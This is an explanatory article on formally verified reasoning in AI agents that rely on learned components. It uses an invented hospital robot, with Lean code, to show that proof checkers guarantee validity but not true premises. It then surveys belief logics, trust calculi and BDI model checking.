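# Formally verified reasoning in AI agents whose premises come from learned components

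## What a proof can and cannot guarantee about an agent's belief

In formally verified reasoning, a computer program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians use it to confirm long proofs, and engineers use it to show that a circuit or a program meets its specification. Before an AI agent acts on a conclusion, a checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from what the agent already believes. A *deductive belief* is one that the agent derives from other beliefs by logical rules. Each chain of deductions starts from *premises*, statements that the agent reasons from without having deduced them. Many of an agent's premises come from *learned components*, parts whose behaviour engineers fitted to data, such as an image classifier or a language model. The checker can establish that a conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true.

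### A robot at a corridor

Consider an invented delivery robot in a hospital. It may enter a corridor if no person is in it, the hospital's written instructions allow it, and the delivery order is current. A camera network with an image classifier supplies the information about people. A language model has translated the instruction sheet into formal conditions, from which the robot's software works out whether entry is allowed. A database record shows whether the order still stands. In Lean, a programming language in which people also write and check proofs, the rule and its proof take eight lines:

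```lean
theorem may_enter
    (Clear Allowed Current MayEnter : Prop)
    (rule : Clear ∧ Allowed ∧ Current → MayEnter)
    (camera : Clear)
    (instructions : Allowed)
    (database : Current) :
    MayEnter :=
  rule (And.intro camera (And.intro instructions database))
```

The first line names the theorem. The second introduces four statements, which mean "no person is in the corridor", "the instructions allow entry", "the order is current" and "the robot may enter"; `Prop` is Lean's word for a statement. The rule comes next, with `∧` meaning "and" and the arrow meaning "if … then". The lines beginning `camera`, `instructions` and `database` each assume one condition and name that assumption. `MayEnter`, alone on its line, is the conclusion. The last line is the proof. `And.intro` takes proofs of two statements and returns a proof of the two joined by "and". Using it twice gives a proof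 of all three conditions together, and applying `rule` to that proof gives `MayEnter`.

So far the theorem is hypothetical. To conclude that the robot may enter now, its software has to assert the assumptions outright, and an assertion without proof is what Lean calls an axiom:

```lean
axiom Clear : Prop
axiom Allowed : Prop
axiom Current : Prop
axiom MayEnter : Prop
axiom rule : Clear ∧ Allowed ∧ Current → MayEnter
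axiom camera : Clear            -- from the image classifier
axiom instructions : Allowed    -- from the translated instructions
axiom database : Current        -- from the order record

theorem enter_now : MayEnter :=
  may_enter Clear Allowed Current MayEnter
    rule camera instructions database
```

Lean accepts this. Suppose that a patient in a grey dressing gown has sat down against a grey wall and the classifier fails to detect her. The software still writes `axiom camera : Clear`, so the file is identical and Lean accepts it again. A better checker would not help, because the four assumptions are consistent with one another. The corridor really is empty at many moments, and nothing in the file distinguishes those moments from this one.

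Some false axioms do far more damage than the camera's. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* gives the example of an axiom that asserts `False`, the statement that has no proof, and derives 1 = 0 from it in one line. Lean accepts this too, but its command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. For `enter_now`, the list contains `rule`, `camera`, `instructions` and `database`, along with the four names of statements. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual warns that using an axiom makes a proof only as trustworthy as the axiom itself, which has to be true and must not contradict the others.

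### Validity and the two senses of soundness

Logicians call an argument *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is valid but not sound: every toaster is made of gold, whatever is made of gold is a time machine, and so every toaster is a time machine. The robot's argument is always valid, but it is sound only when the corridor is empty, the instructions allow entry, the order is current and the rule itself is right.

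"Sound" also describes proof systems. A proof system is sound if it proves only what follows from the premises. Write Γ for a set of premises and φ for a conclusion. Γ ⊢ φ means that the system's rules produce a proof of φ from Γ, while Γ ⊨ φ, read "Γ entails φ", means that φ is true in every situation in which all of Γ is true. The University of Waterloo's *Soundness for Propositional Logic* gives the soundness theorem for the simplest logic, which is that for every Γ and φ, if Γ ⊢ φ then Γ ⊨ φ. The converse, that whatever follows has a proof, is called completeness. An engineer who calls a robot's reasoner "sound" nearly always means that its proof system is sound, but a hospital manager could easily think the engineer means that the robot's conclusions are true.

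What a verified agent gets is therefore a *conditional guarantee*:

> If every premise in Γ is true, and Γ entails φ, then φ is true.

We can check the robot's entailment by hand. Four statements can be true or false in sixteen combinations. The premises `Clear`, `Allowed` and `Current` rule out all but two, and the rule excludes the one in which `MayEnter` is false. `MayEnter` is true in the only combination left. With the patient in the corridor, though, the actual situation is one of the fourteen that the premises excluded, so the guarantee does not apply. A false premise removes the support for the conclusion but does not refute it, since another rule, such as an emergency override, might still permit entry. The proof also does not quantify the doubt that the conclusion inherits from its premises. Quantifying that doubt requires probability theory as well as logic.

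### Proof assistants, kernels and SMT solvers

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks formal statements and proofs written by people or machines. *AIProver* (2026) lists Isabelle/HOL, Rocq and Mizar as others. A proof assistant includes *tactics*, which are commands that search for proof steps, and libraries of finished mathematics, but only a small part of the software, the *kernel*, determines whether a proof passes. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logical language and check them for correctness.

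In most programming languages a type is a kind of data. For example, 3 has the type "natural number". In Lean a statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs, so `camera`, as a proof of `Clear`, has the type `Clear`. An "if … then" statement is the type of functions that turn a proof of the condition into a proof of the consequence, which is why the last line of the robot's theorem looks like an ordinary function call. Lean's kernel checks a proof by checking that an expression has the right type, which is a mechanical task.

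Because the kernel checks the finished proof, it makes no difference who wrote it. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) draws this conclusion for language models, noting that an untrustworthy model can write the proof because a wrong one will not pass. The paper also illustrates the value of checking with a lemma from a standard textbook on system identification, the discipline of fitting models to measured signals. The textbook's proof swaps the order of an infinite double sum, which Lean would not accept without a justification. When the researchers looked for one, they found that the lemma holds with probability one but not for every possible noise sequence, a restriction the textbook omits. A kernel reliably catches gaps of this sort that expert human readers miss.

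An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* instead tries to decide whether a set of formulas, which may include arithmetic, can all be true together. To test whether a conclusion follows, the user gives the solver the premises and the *negation* of the conclusion. For the robot, these are the rule, `Clear`, `Allowed`, `Current` and "not `MayEnter`". All five cannot be true together, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the conclusion follows. Without the camera's premise, the solver finds a counterexample in which `Allowed` and `Current` are true but `Clear` and `MayEnter` are false. On hard problems, the solver may fail to reach an answer.

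Solvers suit routine arithmetic that nobody wants to prove by hand, such as whether an order issued at 10:00 and valid for thirty minutes is still current at 10:17. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) names Dafny and F\*, two programming languages for verified software, as systems built on solvers. However, a solver is a large program, and its answer of "unsatisfiable" has to be taken on trust unless it also produces a proof that a smaller program can check. Neither tool can determine whether the corridor is empty.

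### Why learned components supply the premises

To prove that the camera software detects people, engineers would first need a formal definition of the images that contain a person. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception systems with the help of simulators, explains that there is none because every grid of pixel values is technically an image, few such grids make sense, and nobody can describe which. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked of a vehicle module that tells humans from other objects, "What is the specification for such a module?" They advised specifying the whole vehicle instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object. This avoids having to define a person, but the vehicle still has to sense the distance. Written instructions pose much the same problem, because nobody has a complete set of rules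 for what English sentences mean. A classifier fitted to labelled images or a language model fitted to text often gives the right answer without such a definition, but nobody can prove the answer right without one. The hospital could perhaps replace the cameras with light barriers that count people in and out, and where a simple device like that does the job, it is probably the better source. No such device can interpret an instruction sheet written for nurses.

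An agent can therefore rely on learned components more safely for proofs than for premises. The kernel rejects an invalid proof from a language model, but it accepts a premise from the model or a classifier without checking whether the premise is true.

### Three ways a verified conclusion can be false

A conclusion that passes the checker can still be false if a premise is false, a formal statement does not mean what its author intended, or the checker accepted an invalid proof.

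A false premise can also come from a source other than a camera, and only evidence about the world from outside the proof can correct it. A ward may cancel an order by telephone without updating the database record. The rule is also a premise, and it becomes false if the hospital closes the corridor for disinfection without telling the engineers. A less visible premise lies between the classifier and the proof. The classifier outputs something like a score of 0.03 for the presence of a person, and someone has decided that the software should turn a low score into `Clear`, the statement that no person is there. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) discusses this difficulty using the requirement to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Perceiving the pedestrian, deciding to stop and carrying out the stop each have their own semantics. Verifying any one of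 them may be feasible, but verifying across them is hard.

A mistranslation can cause harm even when every formal premise is true. Suppose the rule sheet allows robots in the corridor outside visiting hours, except while staff are moving a bed, and the language model drops the exception. `Allowed` now means only "it is outside visiting hours". At nine in the evening that is true and the proof is valid, but the robot runs into a bed that staff are moving. One could call this a false premise, using the intended meaning of `Allowed`, but it needs a different repair. No sensor will reveal the error, so someone has to compare the formula with the rule sheet. The name `Allowed` doesn't prevent the error, because the proof would still pass if every statement were named with a single letter.

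Experts make such mistakes as well. Mejari and colleagues point out that in Lean, any number divided by zero equals zero, so a speed limit written as "distance divided by time is at most 1" holds for any distance when the recorded time is zero. A reader can also think a correct theorem proves more than it does. `may_enter` establishes that the robot may enter *if* the corridor is clear. A safety officer wants to know the converse, that the robot enters *only if* the corridor is clear. A robot that drove into corridors at random would not contradict `may_enter`.

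Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, measured how often a language model mistranslates questions in EG-VAR, a working system that answers questions about data tables. The model turns each question into a formal goal, fetches values with software tools and writes a Lean proof. The system publishes the answer only if the kernel accepts the proof. Over 120 questions, the formal goal misstated the question in 3.3% of cases (four questions) with Claude Sonnet and 1.7% (two questions) with the stronger Claude Opus. With so few errors, the difference between the models means little. The questions had been selected to be unambiguous and each concerned a single table, so an instruction sheet full of exceptions is likely to be harder to translate correctly.

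The rarest of these failures is a checker accepting an invalid proof, but it does happen. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The checker is part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not itself check. The base usually includes more than people expect. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib with many generated inputs, which exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which compiled Lean programs run. Lean's language reference lists what a user must still assume after the strictest check it recommends, including that the logic is sound, that the kernel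 implements it correctly, and that the theorem statement contains no human error.

The word "verified" on an agent's output can therefore mean very different things, so it helps to ask what the guarantee excludes. Ren lists the exclusions for EG-VAR. Its guarantee depends on the Lean kernel, the software that runs the tools, and a set of axioms that connect table cells to claims about the world. A pipeline built on language models drafted and audited these axioms in advance. The guarantee does not cover a mismatch between the formal goal and the question, an audited axiom that is wrong, or corrupted source data that passes the validation check. In the hospital, those exclusions would include the dropped exception about beds, the threshold that turns a low score into `Clear`, and the order that the ward cancelled by telephone.

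## Choosing a logic in which to state the agent's beliefs

In the hospital robot's theorem, "no person is in the corridor" is a single statement with no internal structure. That is enough for one corridor at one moment, but a hospital has many corridors, its orders expire, and some of its rules may depend on what a nurse believes. Engineers can state all of this formally, but the more a logic can express, the less a program can settle without human help.

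### From solver formulas to dependent types

SMT solvers work best on a deliberately small language. In it, the rule for corridor 7 might be

> clear7 ∧ allowed7 ∧ (now − issued ≤ 30) → enter7

where `now` and `issued` are times in minutes and the other names are true or false. As long as the arithmetic only adds, subtracts and multiplies by fixed numbers, a solver with enough time and memory always reaches an answer. That stops being true if the rule multiplies unknown whole numbers by each other, since no algorithm decides all such formulas. The small language also has no word for "every", so engineers write a separate copy of the rule for each corridor. This is fine for forty corridors but not for people, because nobody can list in advance everyone who might walk in.

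First-order logic adds "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃), and one rule then covers every corridor c, order o and person p:

> ∀c ∀o (¬∃p In(p, c) ∧ Allowed(c) ∧ Current(o, c) → MayEnter(c, o))

Checking a finished proof in first-order logic always terminates, because the proof has finitely many steps and each must match a fixed rule. Searching for a proof may not. A complete prover eventually finds a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever, and Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can recognise every case in which no proof exists. A robot waiting at a door for a proof that it may enter therefore needs a time limit on the search, and a timeout is not evidence that the rules forbid entry. First-order logic also cannot define "reachable through some finite number of open doors" for an arbitrary floor plan.

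Higher-order logic, the logic of Isabelle/HOL, can define it by quantifying over properties. The isolation ward is reachable from the depot if it has every property P that the depot has and that carries over through open doors:

> ∀P (P(depot) ∧ ∀x ∀y (P(x) ∧ Open(x, y) → P(y)) → P(ward))

To prove in higher-order logic that the ward is unreachable, an engineer names one property P for which the condition for reachability fails, such as "on the depot's side of the fire doors". The robot's rule keeps its first-order form and can include reachability as an extra condition. Proof checking terminates here too, but if P ranges over all properties, no proof system can derive every valid statement. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) adopts the usual remedy, Henkin semantics, which lets P range over a restricted collection of properties. This restores completeness, although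 a search for a proof can still run forever. Types in higher-order logic do not depend on values, so "order for corridor 7" cannot be a type. Each theorem therefore needs an explicit condition that the order belongs to the corridor, and an engineer can forget to include it.

Lean's dependent type theory removes that restriction. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains, its types may depend on values. The robot's rule can then become part of the command that moves the robot:

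```lean
def enter {Corridor : Type} (Order : Corridor → Type)
    (Clear Allowed : Corridor → Prop)
    (Current : (c : Corridor) → Order c → Prop)
    (drive : Corridor → IO Unit)
    (c : Corridor) (o : Order c)
    (_ : Clear c ∧ Allowed c ∧ Current c o) : IO Unit :=
  drive c
```

`Order c` is the type of orders for corridor c, so Lean rejects a call that pairs corridor 7 with an order for corridor 8. The last argument is a proof of the three conditions, so no program can call `enter` without one. This partly enforces the safety officer's "only if", which the theorem `may_enter` did not establish, but the proof can still rest on a false axiom, and other code might call `drive` directly.

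Proof search in dependent type theory is not guaranteed to succeed, and even checking a proof can be slow. The prover's kernel may have to compute before it can tell that `Order (3 + 4)` and `Order 7` are the same type. *Quadratic type checking for objective type theory* (2021) identifies this comparison as the main performance bottleneck in such provers. Even for a simple typed language, its worst-case time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. In Lean's full theory the comparison is undecidable, so the kernel uses a procedure that can fail on some correct proofs. The paper proposes a type theory in which proofs contain the computation steps, so that checking takes quadratic time. Kernels usually handle practical proofs well, but a robot that must decide within a second should probably not depend on a large computation inside the kernel.

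Dependent type theory can express almost everything the hospital wants to say about corridors and orders. However, `Clear c` is a statement about the corridor, and none of the formulas so far is about what the robot, or anyone else, believes.

### Hypotheses, belief operators and evidence

In `may_enter`, the robot believes φ if φ is among the theorem's hypotheses or is derived from them. This is easy to check and needs no new logic, but the robot cannot reason about a belief that it does not share. Suppose a nurse is cleaning the robot's wheels, believing that the robot is switched off. The robot cannot represent the nurse's belief by taking "the robot is switched off" as a hypothesis, because that is false.

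Modal logic handles this with an operator, B, which turns a statement φ into the statement Bφ, "the agent believes φ". In Saul Kripke's standard semantics, Bφ is true if φ is true in every situation, or *world*, compatible with the agent's information. Logics of belief usually add three axioms to the basic rules for B. The agent's beliefs do not contradict each other (Bφ → ¬B¬φ), if it believes something, it believes that it does (Bφ → BBφ), and if it doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't (¬Bφ → B¬Bφ). Logics of belief omit Bφ → φ, which would make every belief true. For the robot, that axiom would mean assuming that the classifier never misses the patient in the grey dressing gown.

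The difficulty comes from two more basic principles:

> **K:** B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ)
>
> **Necessitation:** if φ is provable without premises, so is Bφ

Suppose the agent believes φ₁ and φ₂, and ψ follows from them. Then φ₁ → (φ₂ → ψ) is provable without premises, and necessitation gives B(φ₁ → (φ₂ → ψ)). Applying K once gives B(φ₂ → ψ), and applying it again gives Bψ. The same steps work for any number of beliefs, so the agent believes every consequence of what it believes, however hard it is to find. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*.

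Assuming logical omniscience can make a robot dangerous. Suppose a nurse has read that a blue light means the robot is on, and she can see a blue light. By axiom K, she believes the robot is on. The robot concludes that she will keep her hands clear, and starts to move. But she never put the two facts together. The assumption also makes the robot's model of itself inaccurate, because in the logic it already believes conclusions that its software might need a week to derive.

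Sergei Artemov's *justification logic* replaces B with explicit evidence. *Necessity as justified truth* (2012) reads t:φ as "t is a justification for φ". In *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (2013) it means that the agent believes φ and that t is its justification. The central axiom builds new evidence from old:

> s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ)

If s justifies an implication and t justifies its condition, then the combined term s·t justifies the consequence. Let c, i and d be the robot's evidence for `Clear`, `Allowed` and `Current`, and let r be its evidence for the rule, written as Clear → (Allowed → (Current → MayEnter)). Three applications of the axiom give

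> (((r·c)·i)·d):MayEnter

The term shows how the robot reached its conclusion. If a technician finds that the camera was misaligned, the software can withdraw every conclusion whose term contains c.

Every consequence of the agent's beliefs still has a suitable evidence term, so an engineer who defines "believes φ" as "some term for φ exists" makes the agent logically omniscient again. But a long deduction now needs a long term, and the engineer can instead limit the robot's beliefs to statements whose terms it has built and stored. For the nurse, the robot can count s·t only if something shows that she drew the conclusion, such as her saying so.

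Lean's proofs are already terms of this kind, and `rule (And.intro camera (And.intro instructions database))` records its sources as clearly as the formula above. However, t:φ is itself a formula, so the robot can negate it or use it inside a rule, whereas in Lean "this term proves `MayEnter`" is a result of running the checker, not a formula. Neither notation shows how reliable the camera is, though Ren's EG-VAR grades its evidence.

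### Embedding a belief logic in a proof assistant

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle have no built-in B, but users can define one. In a *deep embedding*, the formulas of the new logic are data and a separate function defines their truth. In a *shallow embedding*, a formula is directly an expression of the host logic, for example a function from worlds to statements. Both fit into a few lines of Lean, where R relates each world to those compatible with the agent's information:

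```lean
-- deep embedding
inductive Form where
  | atom : String → Form
  | imp  : Form → Form → Form
  | bel  : Form → Form

def holds {W : Type} (R : W → W → Prop)
    (V : String → W → Prop) : W → Form → Prop
  | w, .atom a  => V a w
  | w, .imp p q => holds R V w p → holds R V w q
  | w, .bel p   => ∀ v, R w v → holds R V v p

-- shallow embedding
def B {W : Type} (R : W → W → Prop) (p : W → Prop) : W → Prop :=
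  fun w => ∀ v, R w v → p v

theorem omniscient {W : Type} (R : W → W → Prop) (p q : W → Prop)
    (follows : ∀ v, p v → q v) (w : W) (h : B R p w) : B R q w :=
  fun v hv => follows v (h v hv)
```

The theorem is logical omniscience, which means that an agent who believes p also believes q whenever q is true in every world where p is. The proof takes one line in the shallow version because formulas there are ordinary Lean functions. Isabelle offers the same advantage on a larger scale, since its tools for finding proofs and counterexamples apply directly to shallow formulas. Proving anything about *all* formulas is harder this way because the logic's grammar is no longer an object in the prover. Such proofs need the deep version. For example, *Verified completeness in Henkin-style for intuitionistic propositional logic* (2023) defines the syntax and semantics of a logic inside Lean and proves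 its proof system complete.

An engineer who defines the deep and shallow embeddings in the same file can prove that they agree. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) automated such proofs in Isabelle for modal logic without quantifiers, and Benzmüller and Kirchner extended the method to first-order modal logic. They proved that a formula is valid in their deep embedding exactly when it holds under every interpretation of their lightest shallow one. An engineer can then reason in the shallow embedding, which is more convenient, and carry the result over to the deep one.

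The machine-checked logic may still be wrong for the robot. Benzmüller and Kirchner's semantics has the same individuals in every world, which makes the *Barcan formula* valid. Under this formula, if the robot believes of each person that they are not in the corridor, it believes that nobody is there. But a cautious robot might correctly believe of each person in the building that they are elsewhere and still allow for a visitor it has not counted, so it should not believe that the corridor is empty. Benzmüller and Kirchner leave domains that vary between worlds to future work.

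### Probabilities and trust as typed statements

Another thing the hospital may want to reason about is a test of the camera against its advertised error rate. Higher-order logic and dependent type theory can express such a test once someone has defined probability in them, but none of the logics so far has built-in rules for it. D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking Trustworthiness of Probabilistic Computations in a Typed Natural Deduction System*, designed a calculus called TPTND for such tests. In natural deduction, each logical connective has rules for introducing it into a proof and eliminating it again. The types in TPTND are possible outputs, such as "heads" for a coin or "clear" for the camera. Writing `x : α_a` means that a variable x has the value α with probability a. Writing `t_n : α_f` means that n runs of a process t produced α with frequency f, and a tilde over the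 subscript marks an expected frequency instead of an observed one. The main rules are these:

| Rule | What it takes | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | n separate runs of t | the frequency f of output α |
| Update | frequency f in n runs and g in m runs | frequency (nf + mg)/(n + m) in n + m runs |
| + introduction | expected frequencies a and b of two exclusive outputs of t | a + b for "one or the other" |
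| × introduction | expected frequencies a and b for independent processes t and u | ab for the pair of outputs |
| → elimination | β with expected frequency b given α, and α with a | ab for α followed by β |
| Trust introduction | intended probability a, observed frequency f in n runs, difference at most ε(n) | Trust(`u_n : α_f`) |

A matching rule derives UTrust, or distrust, when the difference exceeds the threshold ε(n), which users choose, for instance from a 95% confidence interval. In one of D'Asaro and colleagues' examples, an unknown die lands on five in 5 of 10 throws. The interval runs from 0.19 to 0.81 and excludes 1/6, a fair die's probability of a five, so the calculus derives UTrust. After twenty more throws, the total is 8 fives in 30. The interval is now 0.12 to 0.46, which includes 1/6, so the calculus derives Trust.

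Suppose the supplier of the robot's camera claims that it misses 1% of people, but in testing it misses 12 in 500 images. The 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 4.2%, so the verdict is UTrust. The opposite verdict, Trust, means only that the data have not refuted the claim. A camera that misses one person in five has about an 11% chance of missing no one in ten test images, and the verdict on the claimed 1% would then be Trust. The same thing happens in D'Asaro and colleagues' example of software that shortlists job applicants. A shortlist with two women among ten candidates passes a test against the Italian population, while one with seven among thirty fails, although its share of women is higher.

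D'Asaro and colleagues also state that combining trusted outputs preserves trust, but in their 2022 proof they wrongly assume that the error in a product is at most the larger of the two separate errors. If two components each have an expected frequency of 0.9 and an observed frequency of 1, both errors are 0.1, but the products are 0.81 and 1, which differ by 0.19. The sum of the separate errors would be a safe bound. The journal version, *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations*, restates at least one neighbouring theorem, so the proof of this one is worth checking there before relying on it.

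A proof assistant would probably have caught the slip. In 2022 D'Asaro and colleagues left a version of the calculus for Coq, now called Rocq, to future work. Only a non-probabilistic predecessor had one. According to Ceragioli and Primiero's *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025), a tool called BRIO implements the calculus for checking tables of data. In *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024), Coraglia, Genco and colleagues used it to measure fairness across demographic groups in a German credit dataset. They were auditing a dataset rather than verifying an agent's reasoning as it acts. A later variant, TNDPQ, assigns a probability to the output for a particular case. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) uses it to compare a system with a copy that has different training data or a different learning algorithm,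 which would interest a hospital whose supplier retrains the classifier.

### Beliefs, obligations and goals

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu's *cognitive calculi* are built for rules about what agents believe and ought to do. *Strength Factors* (2017) describes each calculus as a modal logic with quantifiers and types. The types prevent, for example, an agent from appearing where a time belongs. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) presents a small calculus, 𝒞¹, with three operators. B(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t, O(a, t, φ, ψ) means that a ought to do ψ if φ holds, and G(a, t, ψ) means that a has ψ as a goal.

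The calculus has one rule for ordinary reasoning, one for beliefs and one for obligations:

- From "φ or χ" and "ψ or not χ", infer "φ or ψ". This is *resolution*, a standard rule of first-order provers.
- If an agent believes two statements of this form at times t₁ and t₂, it believes the result at any time t no earlier than either.
- If an agent believes φ, and believes that it ought to do ψ if φ holds, it has ψ as a goal.

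Suppose the instruction sheet tells robots to wait while staff are moving a bed. Once the robot believes that staff are moving a bed, the third rule gives it the goal of waiting. If the robot believes at 10:00 that the corridor is clear, and at 10:17 that a clear corridor may be entered, the second rule lets it conclude at 10:17 that it may enter. Carrying old beliefs forward suits an order that is valid for thirty minutes but not a camera reading. An engineer can avoid this problem by putting the time inside the statement, so that the robot believes "the corridor was clear at 10:00". Omniscience also largely remains, because an agent in 𝒞¹ believes whatever resolution can derive from its beliefs.

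The software has to keep ordinary first-order reasoning out of these beliefs. Suppose the grey-gowned patient is in corridor 7, so that "corridor 7" and "the corridor with the patient in it" name the same place. A first-order prover may swap the names anywhere, so if B were an ordinary predicate, it could turn "the robot believes corridor 7 is clear" into "the robot believes the corridor with the patient in it is clear". Govindarajulu and colleagues prevent this by *shadowing*. Their program replaces each belief, obligation or goal with a meaningless symbol and calls a first-order prover. If the prover finds no proof, the program restores the formulas, applies the rules for beliefs and obligations, and tries again.

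The prover is open source, but Govindarajulu and colleagues left the proof that their algorithm is sound and complete to future work. According to *Strength Factors*, researchers have used cognitive calculi to automate the *false-belief task*, a psychological test in which one predicts the behaviour of someone who is mistaken. They have also modelled weakness of will and the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle for actions with both good and bad consequences. These calculi have probably come closest to a working agent in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), which tried them in a "microworld", a small artificial setting.

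### What the robot needs

The robot's logic should be expressive enough to state the hospital's rules, yet simple enough for a solver to give an answer while the robot is at the door. One way to meet both requirements is to use two logics. Engineers can state the general rule in Lean, for all corridors and orders, and prove what they need about it in advance, when a slow proof does no harm. At the door, the robot needs the rule only for one corridor and one order, which can be written as a formula without quantifiers that a solver can decide quickly.

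A belief operator is worth adding only if the robot has to reason *within* someone's beliefs. Consider the rule "do not move while a nurse thinks the robot is off". If the nurse presses a button before she starts cleaning, the robot can follow this rule without the operator, because "the button is pressed" is an ordinary premise. If the robot must work out what she thinks from what she has seen, it needs the operator, and its designers have to decide how many of the consequences she is likely to have drawn. A shallow embedding is enough to try out such rules, but a proof about every rule the hospital might write requires a deep embedding.

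Evidence terms are useful even without an operator, and Lean's proof terms already provide them if each premise has its own name. A statistical calculus such as TPTND suits the camera's acceptance test better than the decision at the door, because passing 500 test images does not show that this corridor is empty now. Using two languages also requires a program to turn the general rule into the formula for corridor 7, and if that program drops a condition, the solver will correctly solve a formula that does not match the rule.

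## Verifying the reasoning program or checking each inference

At the corridor door, a program has to combine the camera's report, the translated instructions and the order record into a decision. Engineers can make sure that it reasons validly in two ways. They can *verify the reasoner*, which means proving once, before the robot goes into service, that the program only draws valid conclusions. Or they can leave the program unverified, require a proof with every conclusion, and *check each inference* with a small separate program. For premises Γ, a conclusion φ and a proof p, the two guarantees look much alike:

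> **Verified reasoner:** for all Γ and φ, if reasoner(Γ, φ) = yes, then Γ ⊨ φ
>
> **Checked inferences:** for all Γ, φ and p, if check(Γ, φ, p) = yes, then Γ ⊨ φ

Verifying the reasoning program requires the reasoner to be correct, while checking each inference relies on a correct checker instead. A reasoner searches for conclusions, so it tends to be large, full of shortcuts and often revised. A checker only compares the steps of a finished proof with a list of rules, so it can be short and stay the same for years.

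| | Verified reasoner | Checked inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Work in advance | a proof about the whole reasoner | a small, reliable checker |
| Work for each conclusion | the reasoning alone | the reasoning, a written proof and a check |
| After a change to the reasoner | engineers must repair the proof | nothing to redo |
| Effect of a bug in the reasoner | the proof fails before the robot enters service | the robot may lack a conclusion at the door |
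| Trusted base | the verification tool, the formal model of the program, the compiler and the hardware | the checker, its compiler and the hardware |

Some provers combine program verification with checking each inference. DTU Compute's publication list *Alexander Birch Jensen* includes a 2016 verification in Isabelle of a first-order prover in the "LCF style". In this design, only the few functions that implement the rules of inference can create a theorem, and the rest of the prover may call them in any order. Engineers then need to verify only those functions, and nobody has to store a proof.

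For a language model, checking each inference is the only realistic choice. Verifying the model itself would require a proof covering billions of parameters and every possible input, and each new version would need a new proof. A proof checker like the one in Ren's EG-VAR can check inferences from any model without such a proof.

However, a proof checker examines one conclusion at a time. The hospital may also want to know that the robot never enters a corridor during a shift without believing the corridor is clear. This is a claim about every possible run of the robot's program, so someone has to verify the program.

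### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Such a proof is feasible if the program that makes decisions is short and states its reasons. *Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents have programs of this kind. Their beliefs are stored formulas, their desires are long-term goals, and their intentions are the goals they are currently pursuing. A programmer writes plans that connect them. In GWENDOLEN, a BDI language, a plan for the hospital robot might look like this:

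```
+!deliver : { B clear, B allowed, B current } <- enter_corridor;
```

The plan becomes relevant when the agent adopts the goal `deliver`, but the agent may use the plan only if it holds the three beliefs in braces. The action is written after the arrow. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes that a BDI agent make the high-level decisions of robots in places such as nuclear waste stores, and that neural networks be restricted to narrower functions such as classifying images.

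Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verified such agents by *model checking*, which explores every possible run of a system. Their tool, AJPF, runs the agent's actual program on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to any choice and try the alternatives. The environment is harder to handle because nobody can list everything that might happen around a robot, so they listed the perceptions that could reach the agent and had AJPF try all combinations each time the agent acted.

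One of their agents controls a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried by an earthquake. AJPF verified this property:

> □(Bₛ can_leave ⇒ (Bₛ found ∨ Bₛ area_empty))

Here □ means "at every moment" and Bₛ means "the searching robot s believes". Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty.

Every statement in the formula is inside a B, so the property covers all the beliefs that the program can reach but none of the facts. When the robot is in a square and has no belief that a human is there, it records the square as empty and moves on. If the survivor is in the fifth square and the sensor misses her, the robot records all nine squares as empty, concludes that the area is empty and leaves her behind. The verified property still holds, because AJPF checked the run in which the sensor reports nobody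 in any square, and that check did not depend on whether anyone was there.

To prove something about the survivor herself, Dennis and colleagues added assumptions about the world:

> **Correct sensors:** Bₛ human ⇔ the robot and the human are in the same square
>
> **Correct movement:** for every square, Bₛ at(square) ⇔ the robot is in that square

If both hold at every moment and the human stays in one square of the grid, the robot eventually finds her. Another prover confirmed this from the properties AJPF verified. Without the assumption that she stays still, the proof fails, because she and the robot could keep missing each other. The guarantee covers a whole run, but it depends on these explicit premises. In the hospital, the "correct sensors" premise fails for the patient in the grey dressing gown.

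The position of the belief operator B can also matter. Dennis and colleagues replace the usual safety requirement □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad. They paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that would be □¬B bad, which is easier to satisfy. A robot with its camera unplugged never believes that a person is in the corridor, so it satisfies the paraphrase even while driving without being able to see. The formula requires it to believe at every moment that nobody is there, which is safer unless the program treats "nothing seen" as "nobody there", as the rescue robot's does.

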